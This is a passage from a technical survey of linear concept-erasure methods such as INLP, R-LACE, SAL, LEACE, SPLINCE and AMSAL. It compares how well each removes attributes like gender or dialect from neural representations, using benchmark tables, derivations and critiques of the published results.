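| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.022 | 0.073 |

R-LACE roughly halved the associations but did not eliminate them. The comparison also puts INLP at a disadvantage by stopping it after one round, when it would normally run for more. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports INLP scores of 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310 on three WEAT tests after 35 rounds, compared with 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110 for mean projection. (These scores appear to be on a smaller scale than those in the table.) INLP might therefore seem to remove traces of gender that a single projection misses.

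To test this, the same paper followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. Over 500 runs, the average score matched INLP's on the first test, was slightly worse on the second, and was close to zero on the third, where INLP had overshot. Random projections alone usually did not lower the scores. Most of the extra improvement therefore seems to come from deleting arbitrary dimensions after the main gender direction is removed.

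The same experiment helps explain why INLP raised the SimLex-999 similarity score from 0.373 to 0.489, a gain that had puzzled INLP's inventors. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear probe could hardly detect gender. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average of 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447. The gain is therefore poor evidence that INLP removes gender while preserving meaning. Removing one dimension hardly changes the score. Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.399 before erasure, 0.392 after R-LACE and 0.395 after one round of INLP.

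Changes in words' nearest neighbours show the damage more directly. Thirty-five rounds of INLP replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while mean projection replaced 8. For the 15 random words that Ravfogel and colleagues list, one-dimensional R-LACE replaced 2 of 45 neighbours. In one case, "california" replaced "government" among the neighbours of "state".

### Biographies

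Ravfogel and colleagues then erased gender from BERT vectors of the biographies and retrained a linear classifier to predict the profession. The paper's tables differ between versions, and these figures are from the corrected seventh version. Without fine-tuning BERT, removing one dimension with R-LACE lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.84% to 52.16%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.91% to 79.21%. INLP had to remove 50 dimensions for similar erasure, which lowered profession accuracy to 71.27%.

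The number of deleted dimensions explains only part of INLP's loss. When both methods removed 100 dimensions in the conference version of the paper, profession accuracy fell from 79.14% to 77.28% with R-LACE and to 71.94% with INLP. This is probably because, once R-LACE has removed the mean difference, the game's objective doesn't favor any further direction over another. INLP continues to remove directions that predict gender in the training data, and many of these also help to distinguish professions.

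The results were different when Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the profession task before erasure. In the corrected table, gender accuracy for this model rises from 85.42% before erasure to 96.30% after one round of INLP. A projection can't add information about gender, so the first number is probably a mistake or the result of a badly trained probe. The conference version gives a more plausible 96.89% before erasure and 93.52% after one round.

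In that version, one-dimensional R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to 54.59%, and 100 rounds of INLP reduced it to 53.04%. Both methods kept profession accuracy within 0.2 points of its original 85.12%. The extra dimensions that INLP removes therefore matter much less once a model has specialised in the task we want to preserve.

Training BERT against an adversary left gender readable to new probes. In the conference version, those probes reached 99.23% accuracy when the adversary was a linear classifier and 99.57% when it was a small neural network. Both figures are higher than for the specialised model, which was trained without an adversary.

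### Faces

Images let us see what a projection changes. Ravfogel and colleagues shrank photographs of celebrities to 50 × 50 greyscale images, treated each as a vector of 2,500 pixel values, and erased six concepts one at a time: glasses, smiles, moustaches, beards, baldness and hats. For each concept, removing one dimension was enough to bring a linear classifier's accuracy within one percentage point of the majority rate.

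Erasing "smile" blurred the area around the mouth. Erasing "glasses" put dark smudges resembling sunglasses on every face, including those that originally had no glasses. This still counts as successful erasure, because a classifier can't tell the groups apart if everyone seems to wear glasses. It also shows that an erased vector doesn't have to look like a neutral example.

### SAL on tweets and biographies

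Shao and colleagues (2022) compared SAL with INLP on the tweet experiment described earlier, which predicts sentiment and erases dialect. The skew is the share of happy tweets in African American English, and also the share of sad tweets in Standard American English. The test set was balanced, so using dialect as a clue to sentiment didn't help there. SAL removed two dimensions:

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, SAL | TPR gap before | TPR gap, INLP | TPR gap, SAL |
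| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

SAL did better at the first three levels of skew. At 0.8, INLP had a much smaller gap, but its sentiment classifier was right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier whose answers hardly depend on the tweet treats both groups alike, so its gap is close to zero. INLP doesn't always reduce accuracy this much, since Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) got 67% at the same skew in their own experiment.

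The trade-off was more even on the biographies. With vectors from FastText, which averages the vectors of a text's words, profession accuracy was 0.75 before erasure, 0.71 after INLP and 0.76 after SAL. The TPR gap fell from 0.20 to 0.09 with INLP and to 0.12 with SAL. With BERT, INLP reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69 and the gap from 0.21 to 0.06, while SAL reduced them to 0.78 and 0.09. SAL thus achieved four fifths of INLP's reduction in the BERT gap while losing about a fifth as much accuracy, but INLP is still the better choice if only the gap matters.

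### If the task classifier stays as it was

All these experiments retrained the task classifier on the edited vectors. That may be impossible if the classifier belongs to someone else. Shao and colleagues (2022) found that a classifier trained on the original biographies often no longer worked well after erasure with either method. They therefore tried a partial edit,

λP + (1 − λ)I

where λ = 0 leaves the vectors alone and λ = 1 applies the full projection. The old classifiers' accuracy on both gender and profession fell as λ rose. Above λ = 0.4, profession accuracy fell much faster with INLP than with SAL. As with the fractional matrices of R-LACE, a newly trained probe could undo the edit for any λ below 1, so a partial edit only limits classifiers that already exist.

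Holstege and colleagues later measured how the full projection affects accuracy on all 28 professions. SAL lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 78.4% when they kept the model's old last layer, but only from 81.6% to 81.5% when they retrained it. Most of the task information had therefore survived the projection, but the old layer's weights were unsuitable for using it. LEACE lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points without retraining. SAL reduced the TPR gap from 14.2 points to 13.3 without retraining and to 12.9 with it.

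### Why the TPR gap and probe accuracy disagree

If gender caused the TPR gap and erasure removed gender, the gap should disappear. It doesn't, as these results from the conference version of the R-LACE paper show:

| Model and eraser | Gender accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original BERT, no erasure | 99.32% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 98.98% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
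| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.21% | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.48% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| R-LACE, 100 dimensions | 52.77% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| BERT trained on professions, no erasure | 96.89% | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.59% | 0.117 | 0.794 |

On the original BERT, one-dimensional R-LACE removed almost everything a linear probe could use, but the gap shrank by only a quarter. On the specialised model, the gap shrank by 5%, less than the variation between runs. The last column shows that the classifier still favours women more in professions where women are common, even after erasure. Removing another 99 dimensions with R-LACE lowered the gap a little further, although the probe already had almost nothing left to use. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that the connection between the two measures is unclear and needs more study.

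The mismatch arises partly because linear erasure makes the average vector of all women equal to that of all men, while the TPR gap compares women and men *within* a profession, where the averages can still differ.

A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are as many women as men, 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the shares are reversed for men. The first coordinate gives noisy evidence of the job. It is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The second coordinate is +1 for women and −1 for men. The best classifier uses both coordinates and correctly classifies 95.5% of the female nurses but 62.1% of the male ones, a gap of 33 points.

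The averages for women and men differ by (1.2, 2). Deleting that direction leaves a single coordinate, proportional to

(first coordinate) − 0.6 × (second coordinate)

Both genders now average zero, so no linear probe with a convex loss can learn gender. But the edit has lowered every woman's nursing evidence by 0.6 and raised every man's by the same amount. A classifier trained on the new coordinate recognises 65.5% of the female nurses and 94.5% of the male ones, leaving a 29-point gap that now favours men instead of women. The usual summary figure squares the gaps before averaging them, so it would show a small improvement but not the change in direction.

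The reversal arises because women and men hold different jobs. The projection has to treat female and male nurses differently to make the overall averages equal while keeping some evidence about the job. The correlation remains positive in the biographies, so erasure has not reversed the general pattern there.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* describes a method that more closely matches what the TPR gap measures. It computes the mean difference between women and men separately for each of the 28 professions and deletes these directions. With BERT vectors, the gap was 0.083 versus 0.065 for INLP, and profession accuracy was 75.2% versus 74.7%. With FastText, the gap was 0.092 versus 0.103 for INLP, and accuracy was two points higher. With plain word counts, the gap fell to 0.001, a 99.4% reduction that is anomalously large compared with the other two results.

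### Later tests

SAL's good results on biographies did not fully carry over to larger models. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, tested it on a multilingual version of the dataset with multilingual BERT and two language models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their results for the English biographies, in percent, were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, SAL | TPR gap before | TPR gap, INLP | TPR gap, SAL |
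| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual BERT | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.5 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

SAL still reduced the gap more than INLP, but on the two larger models it lowered accuracy by two to three points while narrowing the gap by only about one. INLP had almost no effect, though its effects in 2022 were large. The benefit of SAL also varied by language. When the same researchers fitted it to French biographies, the gap fell by 3.4 to 5.7 points and accuracy fell by at most half a point. In German, the gap fell by 5.2 points on Llama but not at all on Mistral.

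Accuracy fell much more when the concept and the task were closely linked. Using posts from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, the same team erased the author's reputation and predicted whether readers found a post helpful. Upvotes determine helpfulness in this dataset and are also a major source of reputation. With Llama on Portuguese posts, SAL cut the TPR gap from 22.4 to 8.8 points, but accuracy fell from 82.6% to 64.4%.

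SAL did better on reputation in a newer Stack Exchange benchmark. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, averaged results over BERT, Llama and Mistral, and deleted 50 random directions as a control. On the programming site Stack Overflow, SAL reduced the reputation gap from 8.6 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. Deleting random directions only reduced the gap to 7.7 points, so SAL's effect came from the specific directions it removed.

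SAL did not reduce the gender gap, however. On Super User, a site about computer problems, the gap was 11.6 points before and after. Shao and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak gender results to small initial gaps. That explanation fits Stack Overflow, where the gap was 0.3 points, but not Super User, where gender had the largest gap of the five attributes. Label errors may have contributed, since the researchers inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names. They did not test INLP, R-LACE or LEACE.

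An independent comparison of R-LACE and INLP put INLP slightly ahead. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied how BERT chooses between verbs such as "lock" and "locks". They tried to erase whether the subject is singular or plural without changing what the vector reveals about another nearby noun. For this they trained probes on unedited vectors and applied them to the edited ones. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on two measures:

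- *Completeness* is 1 if the probe gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability after the edit, and 0 if it is certain of either.
- *Selectivity* is 1 if the probe's probabilities for the other noun don't change at all.

In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and R-LACE scored 0.30, each at its best setting (8 deleted dimensions for INLP and 33 for R-LACE). Both scored 0.78 for selectivity at those settings. A related method that pushes vectors towards the opposite value, instead of erasing the value, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

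The low completeness scores are compatible with the evidence that R-LACE prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. Canby and colleagues did not retrain their probes on the edited vectors, and a probe that hasn't been retrained can make confident predictions even when the vectors no longer contain usable information. Their test is relevant to someone who feeds edited vectors back into an unchanged model to see how its behaviour changes. Neither method worked well for that purpose, and R-LACE's more direct search for the best projection gave it no advantage over INLP.

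## How much else is lost, and can a closed-form eraser lose less?

To defeat linear probes, a projection has to send the columns of Σ_XZ to zero. This determines which directions it deletes but not which subspace it projects onto. R-LACE and SAL use orthogonal projections. *LEACE* proves that these usually move the data further than necessary, and gives a formula for the linear eraser that moves it least.

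### Filling in the deleted coordinate

Suppose the concept has two values and the data are centred. Let s be the coordinate of x along the mean difference δ, and let t be the D − 1 coordinates perpendicular to δ. A linear eraser that guards the concept maps δ to zero, so its output can depend only on t. Mean projection keeps t and sets s to 0.

If s and t are correlated, an eraser that keeps t loses less by replacing s with its best linear prediction from t than by setting s to zero. Linear probes still can't detect the concept, because t, and therefore any linear function of t, has zero covariance with Z.

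Mean projection moves the data by a mean squared distance equal to the variance of s. The replacement moves them by only (1 − R²) times that variance, where R² is the share that the regression on t explains. No other guarding linear eraser moves them less, because least squares gives the best linear prediction of every coordinate. This eraser is LEACE, although the paper derives it differently. The argument applies to each coordinate separately, so LEACE also minimises the squared distance however the directions are weighted.

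However, LEACE and mean projection both preserve t and nothing else, so an unpenalised linear classifier retrained on either output makes the same predictions. The advantage of LEACE is that its edited vectors stay closer to the vectors that an existing classifier or the later layers of a network were trained on.

The two erasers are the same when s is uncorrelated with every other coordinate, that is, when δ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ_XX. *MidSteer* proves a special case, that deleting the concept's direction is LEACE if the data have mean zero and identity covariance.

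### The LEACE formula

Let μ be the average of X and S = Σ_XX^(−1/2) the matrix that whitens the data. LEACE has three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by S, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. Project: delete the columns of SΣ_XZ with an orthogonal projection.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by S⁻¹ and add μ back.

In one line,

r(x) = μ + S⁻¹(I − Q)S(x − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of SΣ_XZ. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.

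For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀδ), with w = Σ_XX⁻¹δ

The vector w points along the weights of a linear regression, and INLP deletes that direction. LEACE moves each point along δ, by a distance that depends on w. Mean projection uses δ for both direction and distance, and INLP uses w for both.

In the two-coordinate example, where X₂ = X₁ + Z, δ points along (0, 1) and w along (−1, 1). LEACE therefore subtracts X₂ − X₁ = Z from the second coordinate, leaving (X₁, X₁). For the point (1, 2), whitening gives (0.45, 1.34), the projection gives (0.89, 0.45), and unwhitening gives (1, 1).

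| Original vector | After deleting X₂ | Squared distance | After LEACE | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | | 1 |

The first round of INLP moves the points a mean squared distance of only 0.5, but it leaves half of Z in each coordinate.

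*Oracle LEACE*, from the same paper, can make even smaller edits, but it needs a label for every vector it edits, whereas ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting. It shifts each vector by the overall average minus the vector's class average. For a two-valued concept, its mean squared distance is that of ordinary LEACE multiplied by the share of the concept's variance that a linear regression on x explains.

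### Distance and accuracy on BERT

*LEACE* compares how accurately a probe can predict gender from the biographies' BERT vectors after erasure with how far erasure moves those vectors. INLP and R-LACE each ran at eight settings, deleting between 1 and 100 dimensions, while LEACE deleted one. Only LEACE reduced a new probe's accuracy to the majority rate with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

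R-LACE could not have done better than LEACE on this measure even with a perfect search, because its best one-dimensional projection is mean projection, which can at most equal LEACE.

The effect on fairness depended on whether the profession classifier was retrained. With the old classifier, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining raised accuracy to 78.1% but raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. Holstege and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in a BERT model trained on professions. LEACE reduced the gap from 14.2 points to 12.1 with the old last layer and to 13.1 with a retrained one.

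### Erasing a concept at every layer

When researchers erase a concept to test whether a model relies on it, the drop in performance is informative only if the erasure removed little else.

The choice of eraser can change which layer of BERT seems to rely most on part of speech. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT then predicted masked words. With the LEACE eraser, accuracy changed only mildly up to layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. With INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions instead of 17, it fell most at layer 6. If the LEACE result is right, INLP alone would place BERT's reliance on part of speech five layers too early.

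Erasing a concept from a single layer may not be enough, since later layers could work it out again. *Concept scrubbing* therefore erases it at every layer:

1. Run a sample of text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited vectors on to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that arrive, and continue in this way to the last layer.

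The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could miss part of the concept.

The experiment scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. It used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. The table gives the average number of bits each model needed to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The random control deleted as many dimensions as the concept occupies, and the last column shows a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

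| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
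| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B added 2.55 bits per byte to the loss with SAL and 1.04 with LEACE. Both erasers delete the same linear information at a given layer, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech by a factor of about 2.5.

Even the LEACE figures probably include some collateral damage. Three of the Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, and losing grammatical categories alone should not cause that. The random control can't resolve this, because it matches the number of deleted dimensions but not the distance moved. LEACE and SAL also differ in more than the slant of the projection. SAL had no added constant in this experiment, so it shifted the average vector at each layer, which LEACE leaves in place.

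LEACE had a problem of its own in early runs. At specific layers of some models, the vectors grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. An orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector, but an oblique one can. The remedy was to compute the total variance after LEACE and, if it exceeded the original, to use the mixture

αP_LEACE + (1 − α)P_SAL

with α chosen to restore the original variance. The mixture still guards the concept, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't raise the total variance of the data used to fit it, so the check presumably catches numerical errors.

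### Preserving the covariance with a task

A small average edit may still remove the few directions that a particular task depends on. Holstege and colleagues therefore proposed SPLINCE, also written SPLICE, which adds a second condition to that of LEACE:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The first condition guards the concept, and the second preserves the covariance between the representation and a chosen task Y. SPLINCE is the map that satisfies both while moving the data least. It whitens and unwhitens as LEACE does, but between those steps it applies an oblique projection whose range includes the task's directions. The two methods give the same map only if the concept's and the task's directions are perpendicular after whitening. If the two sets of directions overlap, no map can satisfy both conditions.

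The two-coordinate example shows what the second condition does. Suppose the task is to predict Y = X₂, which depends equally on X₁ and Z. The covariance of Y with the two coordinates is (1, 2). LEACE changes this to (1, 1), because Z no longer contributes. SPLINCE can't recover the part of Y that came from Z, so it restores (1, 2) by doubling what remains of the second coordinate, which gives (X₁, 2X₁).

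This can make predictions worse. If an existing model reads Y directly from the second coordinate, its mean squared error is 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE, which is also the error if the coordinate is set to zero. A retrained regression has an error of 1 in every case. Preserving covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE.

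In their experiments, it often did so when concept and task were closely linked. One test erased gender from biographies while preserving whether the person was a professor. They varied how strongly the two were associated in the training data and removed the association from the test data. When 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the task, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE outperformed both by more as the association grew, on overall accuracy and on *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept.

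Holstege and colleagues retrained these classifiers with a penalty on large weights. As they weakened the penalty, the differences disappeared, which their theorem on retraining predicts. On all 28 professions, SPLINCE was indistinguishable from SAL and LEACE after retraining, even with a penalty. Without retraining, SPLINCE and LEACE both scored 81.1%.

SPLINCE has more to offer when nobody can retrain the model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which separates words like "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the first and tried to preserve the second. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", where 1 means no effect:

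| Eraser | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed the stereotype effect about equally well. SPLINCE left the strongest factual effect, but on Llama 2 that effect was 1.5 times its original size. Applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers instead of one raised the factual effect to 78.17, five times its original size. In photographs of faces, using SPLINCE to erase smiles while preserving glasses darkened the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lightened it for people who didn't. SPLINCE seems to have exaggerated the remaining evidence in each case, much as it doubles X₁ in the example.

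Holstege and colleagues list this distortion as a limitation, since SPLINCE prioritizes preserving covariance over keeping the edit small. SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. On a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, it improved accuracy more than the other erasers on two of three Llama models, but its performance fell as it was applied to more layers. Holstege and colleagues suspect that preserving covariance with 40 professions at once was too demanding.

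SPLINCE also can't avoid the statistical conflict between concept and task that He and colleagues proved. Its conditions, like those of LEACE, apply to the whole population rather than to each task class separately, so a linear probe may still detect gender within a class.

*MANCE* (2026) limits damage by keeping edits within the natural-representation manifold, the curved region that a model's ordinary vectors occupy. It can be added to any earlier eraser, and the paper reports more precise edits across a wide range of settings. Reweighting the distance in LEACE couldn't achieve this, because LEACE already minimises every weighted squared distance.

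### When two concepts nearly share a direction

The exaggeration follows from the limit on oblique projections in *Hidden not Deleted*, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let u be the direction to preserve and v the direction to delete, both of length 1 and with cosine ρ between them. Then

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s

where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. If Pu = u and Pv = 0, applying P to both sides gives Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²). So P must stretch s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the two requirements contradict each other. In the SPLINCE example, ρ is 0.89 and the map stretches (1, 0) to (1, 2), a factor of 2.24, which is exactly the minimum.

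Allowing small errors helps only a little. If P moves u by a distance a, leaves v with length e and stretches no vector by more than a factor k, then

a + |ρ|e ≥ 1 − k√(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.99, a map that deletes v completely and never more than doubles a vector's length must move u by at least 72% of u's length.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for LEACE, which is that it makes the smallest edit that guards the concept. The guarantee doesn't cover damage to other features. *Hidden not Deleted* tested the extreme case, in which two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. It used 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four coordinates and then reconstruct them. Erasing B with LEACE more than doubled the mean squared error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Removing B's direction with an orthogonal projection raised it to 0.0457, so the choice of projection made almost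 no difference.

### A common framework for the criteria

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* puts these erasers into one framework. It scores each concept, usually by how much the best probe improves on a constant guess, and measures how much of that score is lost when LEACE erases another concept. These numbers are the heights of a landscape, with concepts as peaks and their interactions as the passes between them. The user specifies the desired heights, and an optimiser trains a transformation of the vectors to match them.

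Particular scores and targets recover the earlier methods:

- For R-LACE, the score is L₀ minus the loss of the best logistic probe on Px, and the target is zero. Since L₀ doesn't depend on P, lowering the score means raising the probe's loss, which is the eraser's aim in the game.
- For LEACE, the score is the length of PΣ_XZ, and a target of zero gives the guarding condition.
- For SPLINCE, the target also requires PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

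The framework recovers the constraints these methods impose, but not the maps they use to satisfy them. Deriving the LEACE map still requires choosing the smallest edit that satisfies its constraint. Because the user can choose almost any score, the framework unifies these methods partly by definition.

Its practical use is to reduce the overlap between concept and task before another method erases the concept. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, on bird photographs and biographies, for settings that left little of the concept to linear probes:

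| Eraser | Birds, alone | Birds, overlap reduced first | Biographies, alone | Biographies, overlap reduced first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 27.9 | 66.0 | 59.5 | 81.1 |
| R-LACE | 14.6 | 74.7 | 59.5 | 81.6 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 74.5 | 59.5 | 81.6 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 74.2 | 59.0 | 81.5 |

Without erasure, the figures were 56.5% for the birds and 78.8% for the biographies. R-LACE, LEACE and SPLINCE differ by less than one point in every column, as the retraining theorem predicts for erasers that delete the same directions. The preliminary step made a far larger difference, but it learns from task labels, which R-LACE and LEACE do not use. The step must also do more than an invertible linear map could, since such a map would not change what an unpenalised linear classifier can learn after the erasure.

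## What if concept labels are scarce, unpaired or missing?

Every eraser described so far needs examples with concept labels. These can be hard to get, because many people don't disclose their race or gender and privacy rules can restrict collecting such data. Scarce labels affect spectral methods less than most, since these methods use labels only to estimate Σ_XZ, which for a two-valued concept means estimating two averages. When labels are missing, another variable can replace them in Σ_XZ.

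### A small labelled sample

Using 5% of the labels makes the error in these averages about 4.5 times larger, which SAL may tolerate. INLP is more sensitive to scarce labels because each of its rounds trains a probe with one weight per coordinate, and a probe with many weights and few examples can separate the groups using chance patterns. INLP then deletes a direction that may have little to do with the concept, and the same thing can happen in the next round.

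Shao and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on the tweet experiment, in which the task is sentiment and the concept is dialect. They trained the sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave the erasers dialect labels for only 5,000, and repeated this with ten random subsets. SAL removed two directions:

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, SAL | TPR gap before | TPR gap, INLP | TPR gap, SAL |
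| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

SAL's figures are all within 0.01 of those with the full set of labels. With all the labels, INLP preserved sentiment accuracy at the first three levels of skew, but here its classifier did little better than guessing, so its small gaps are weak evidence of successful erasure.

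One result for SAL looks wrong. With a single direction removed at a skew of 0.5, the paper reports a gap of 0.41, up from 0.14 before erasure, although accuracy didn't change. The same edit with all the labels left the gap at 0.14. The paper doesn't explain the difference. My best guess is a copying error, since 0.41 is 0.14 with its digits swapped.

Labels may also exist in one language but not in another. Shao and colleagues (2025) extend SAL to multiple languages by learning directions from the labeled languages and removing them from the unlabeled one. They report consistent gains over three other methods, particularly when the target language has no labels at all.

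### Labels without matching inputs

Sometimes we know only how common each label is, for example that half the authors in a dataset are women. AMSAL (Assignment-Maximization Spectral Attribute removaL), by Shao and colleagues (2023), guesses which label belongs to which input. It looks for an assignment π and two matrices U and V, each with K perpendicular unit columns, that maximise

Σₙ (Uᵀxₙ)·(Vᵀz_π(n))

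where z_π(n) is the label assigned to input n. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Start with a random assignment.
2. Hold the assignment fixed, compute the covariance matrix it implies, and take the top K pairs of singular vectors as U and V.
3. Hold U and V fixed, and assign each input the label that makes the sum largest. The number of inputs per label must stay within 20% to 30% of its known frequency, so this step is an integer linear programme.
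4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, from three random starting points, and keep the result with the highest objective.
5. Delete the top left singular vectors, as SAL does, or pass the guessed labels to another eraser such as INLP.

A weakness of the objective is that it can stop depending on the concept. This is easiest to see when the concept has two values, coded as +1 and −1. For any direction u, the best assignment gives +1 to the points where u·xₙ is positive and −1 to the rest. If the limits on group size allow this, the objective becomes Σₙ|u·xₙ|, which measures only how widely the data spread along u.

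Suppose sentiment sets the first coordinate to +2 or −2, dialect sets the second to +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. With one point for each combination, splitting by dialect scores 4 and splitting by sentiment scores 8. Both splits satisfy the limits on group size, so AMSAL chooses the sentiment split, then erases the sentiment information that the task needs and leaves dialect intact.

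Shao and colleagues justify the objective by arguing that the true matching very probably has larger singular values than a random shuffle of the labels. This is plausible, but AMSAL searches for the best assignment, which can score higher than the true one, as in the example. Their formal proof also has a gap, because it assumes that X and Z are independent given a hidden variable and that both average zero for every value of that variable. Together, these assumptions would make the covariance of X and Z zero.

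On GloVe, AMSAL assigned every gender label correctly, and so did k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Shao and colleagues conclude that this dataset is "trivial to debias". The other results varied widely:

| Data and concept | Correct assignments | Accuracy before | Accuracy, AMSAL | Accuracy, SAL with true labels | TPR gap before | TPR gap, AMSAL | TPR gap, SAL with true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
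| Biographies (BERT), gender | 85% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Biographies (FastText), gender | about 55% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Balanced tweets, dialect | 55–59% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

With BERT, the guessed labels worked as well as the true ones, but neither narrowed the gap much. SAL had more than halved the gap in the 2022 experiments, and the later paper, where SAL was fitted on 30,000 biographies, doesn't explain the weaker result. With FastText, AMSAL's assignments were barely better than chance. A list of gendered words gave labels that were over 96% correct, and SAL did as well with those as with the true labels.

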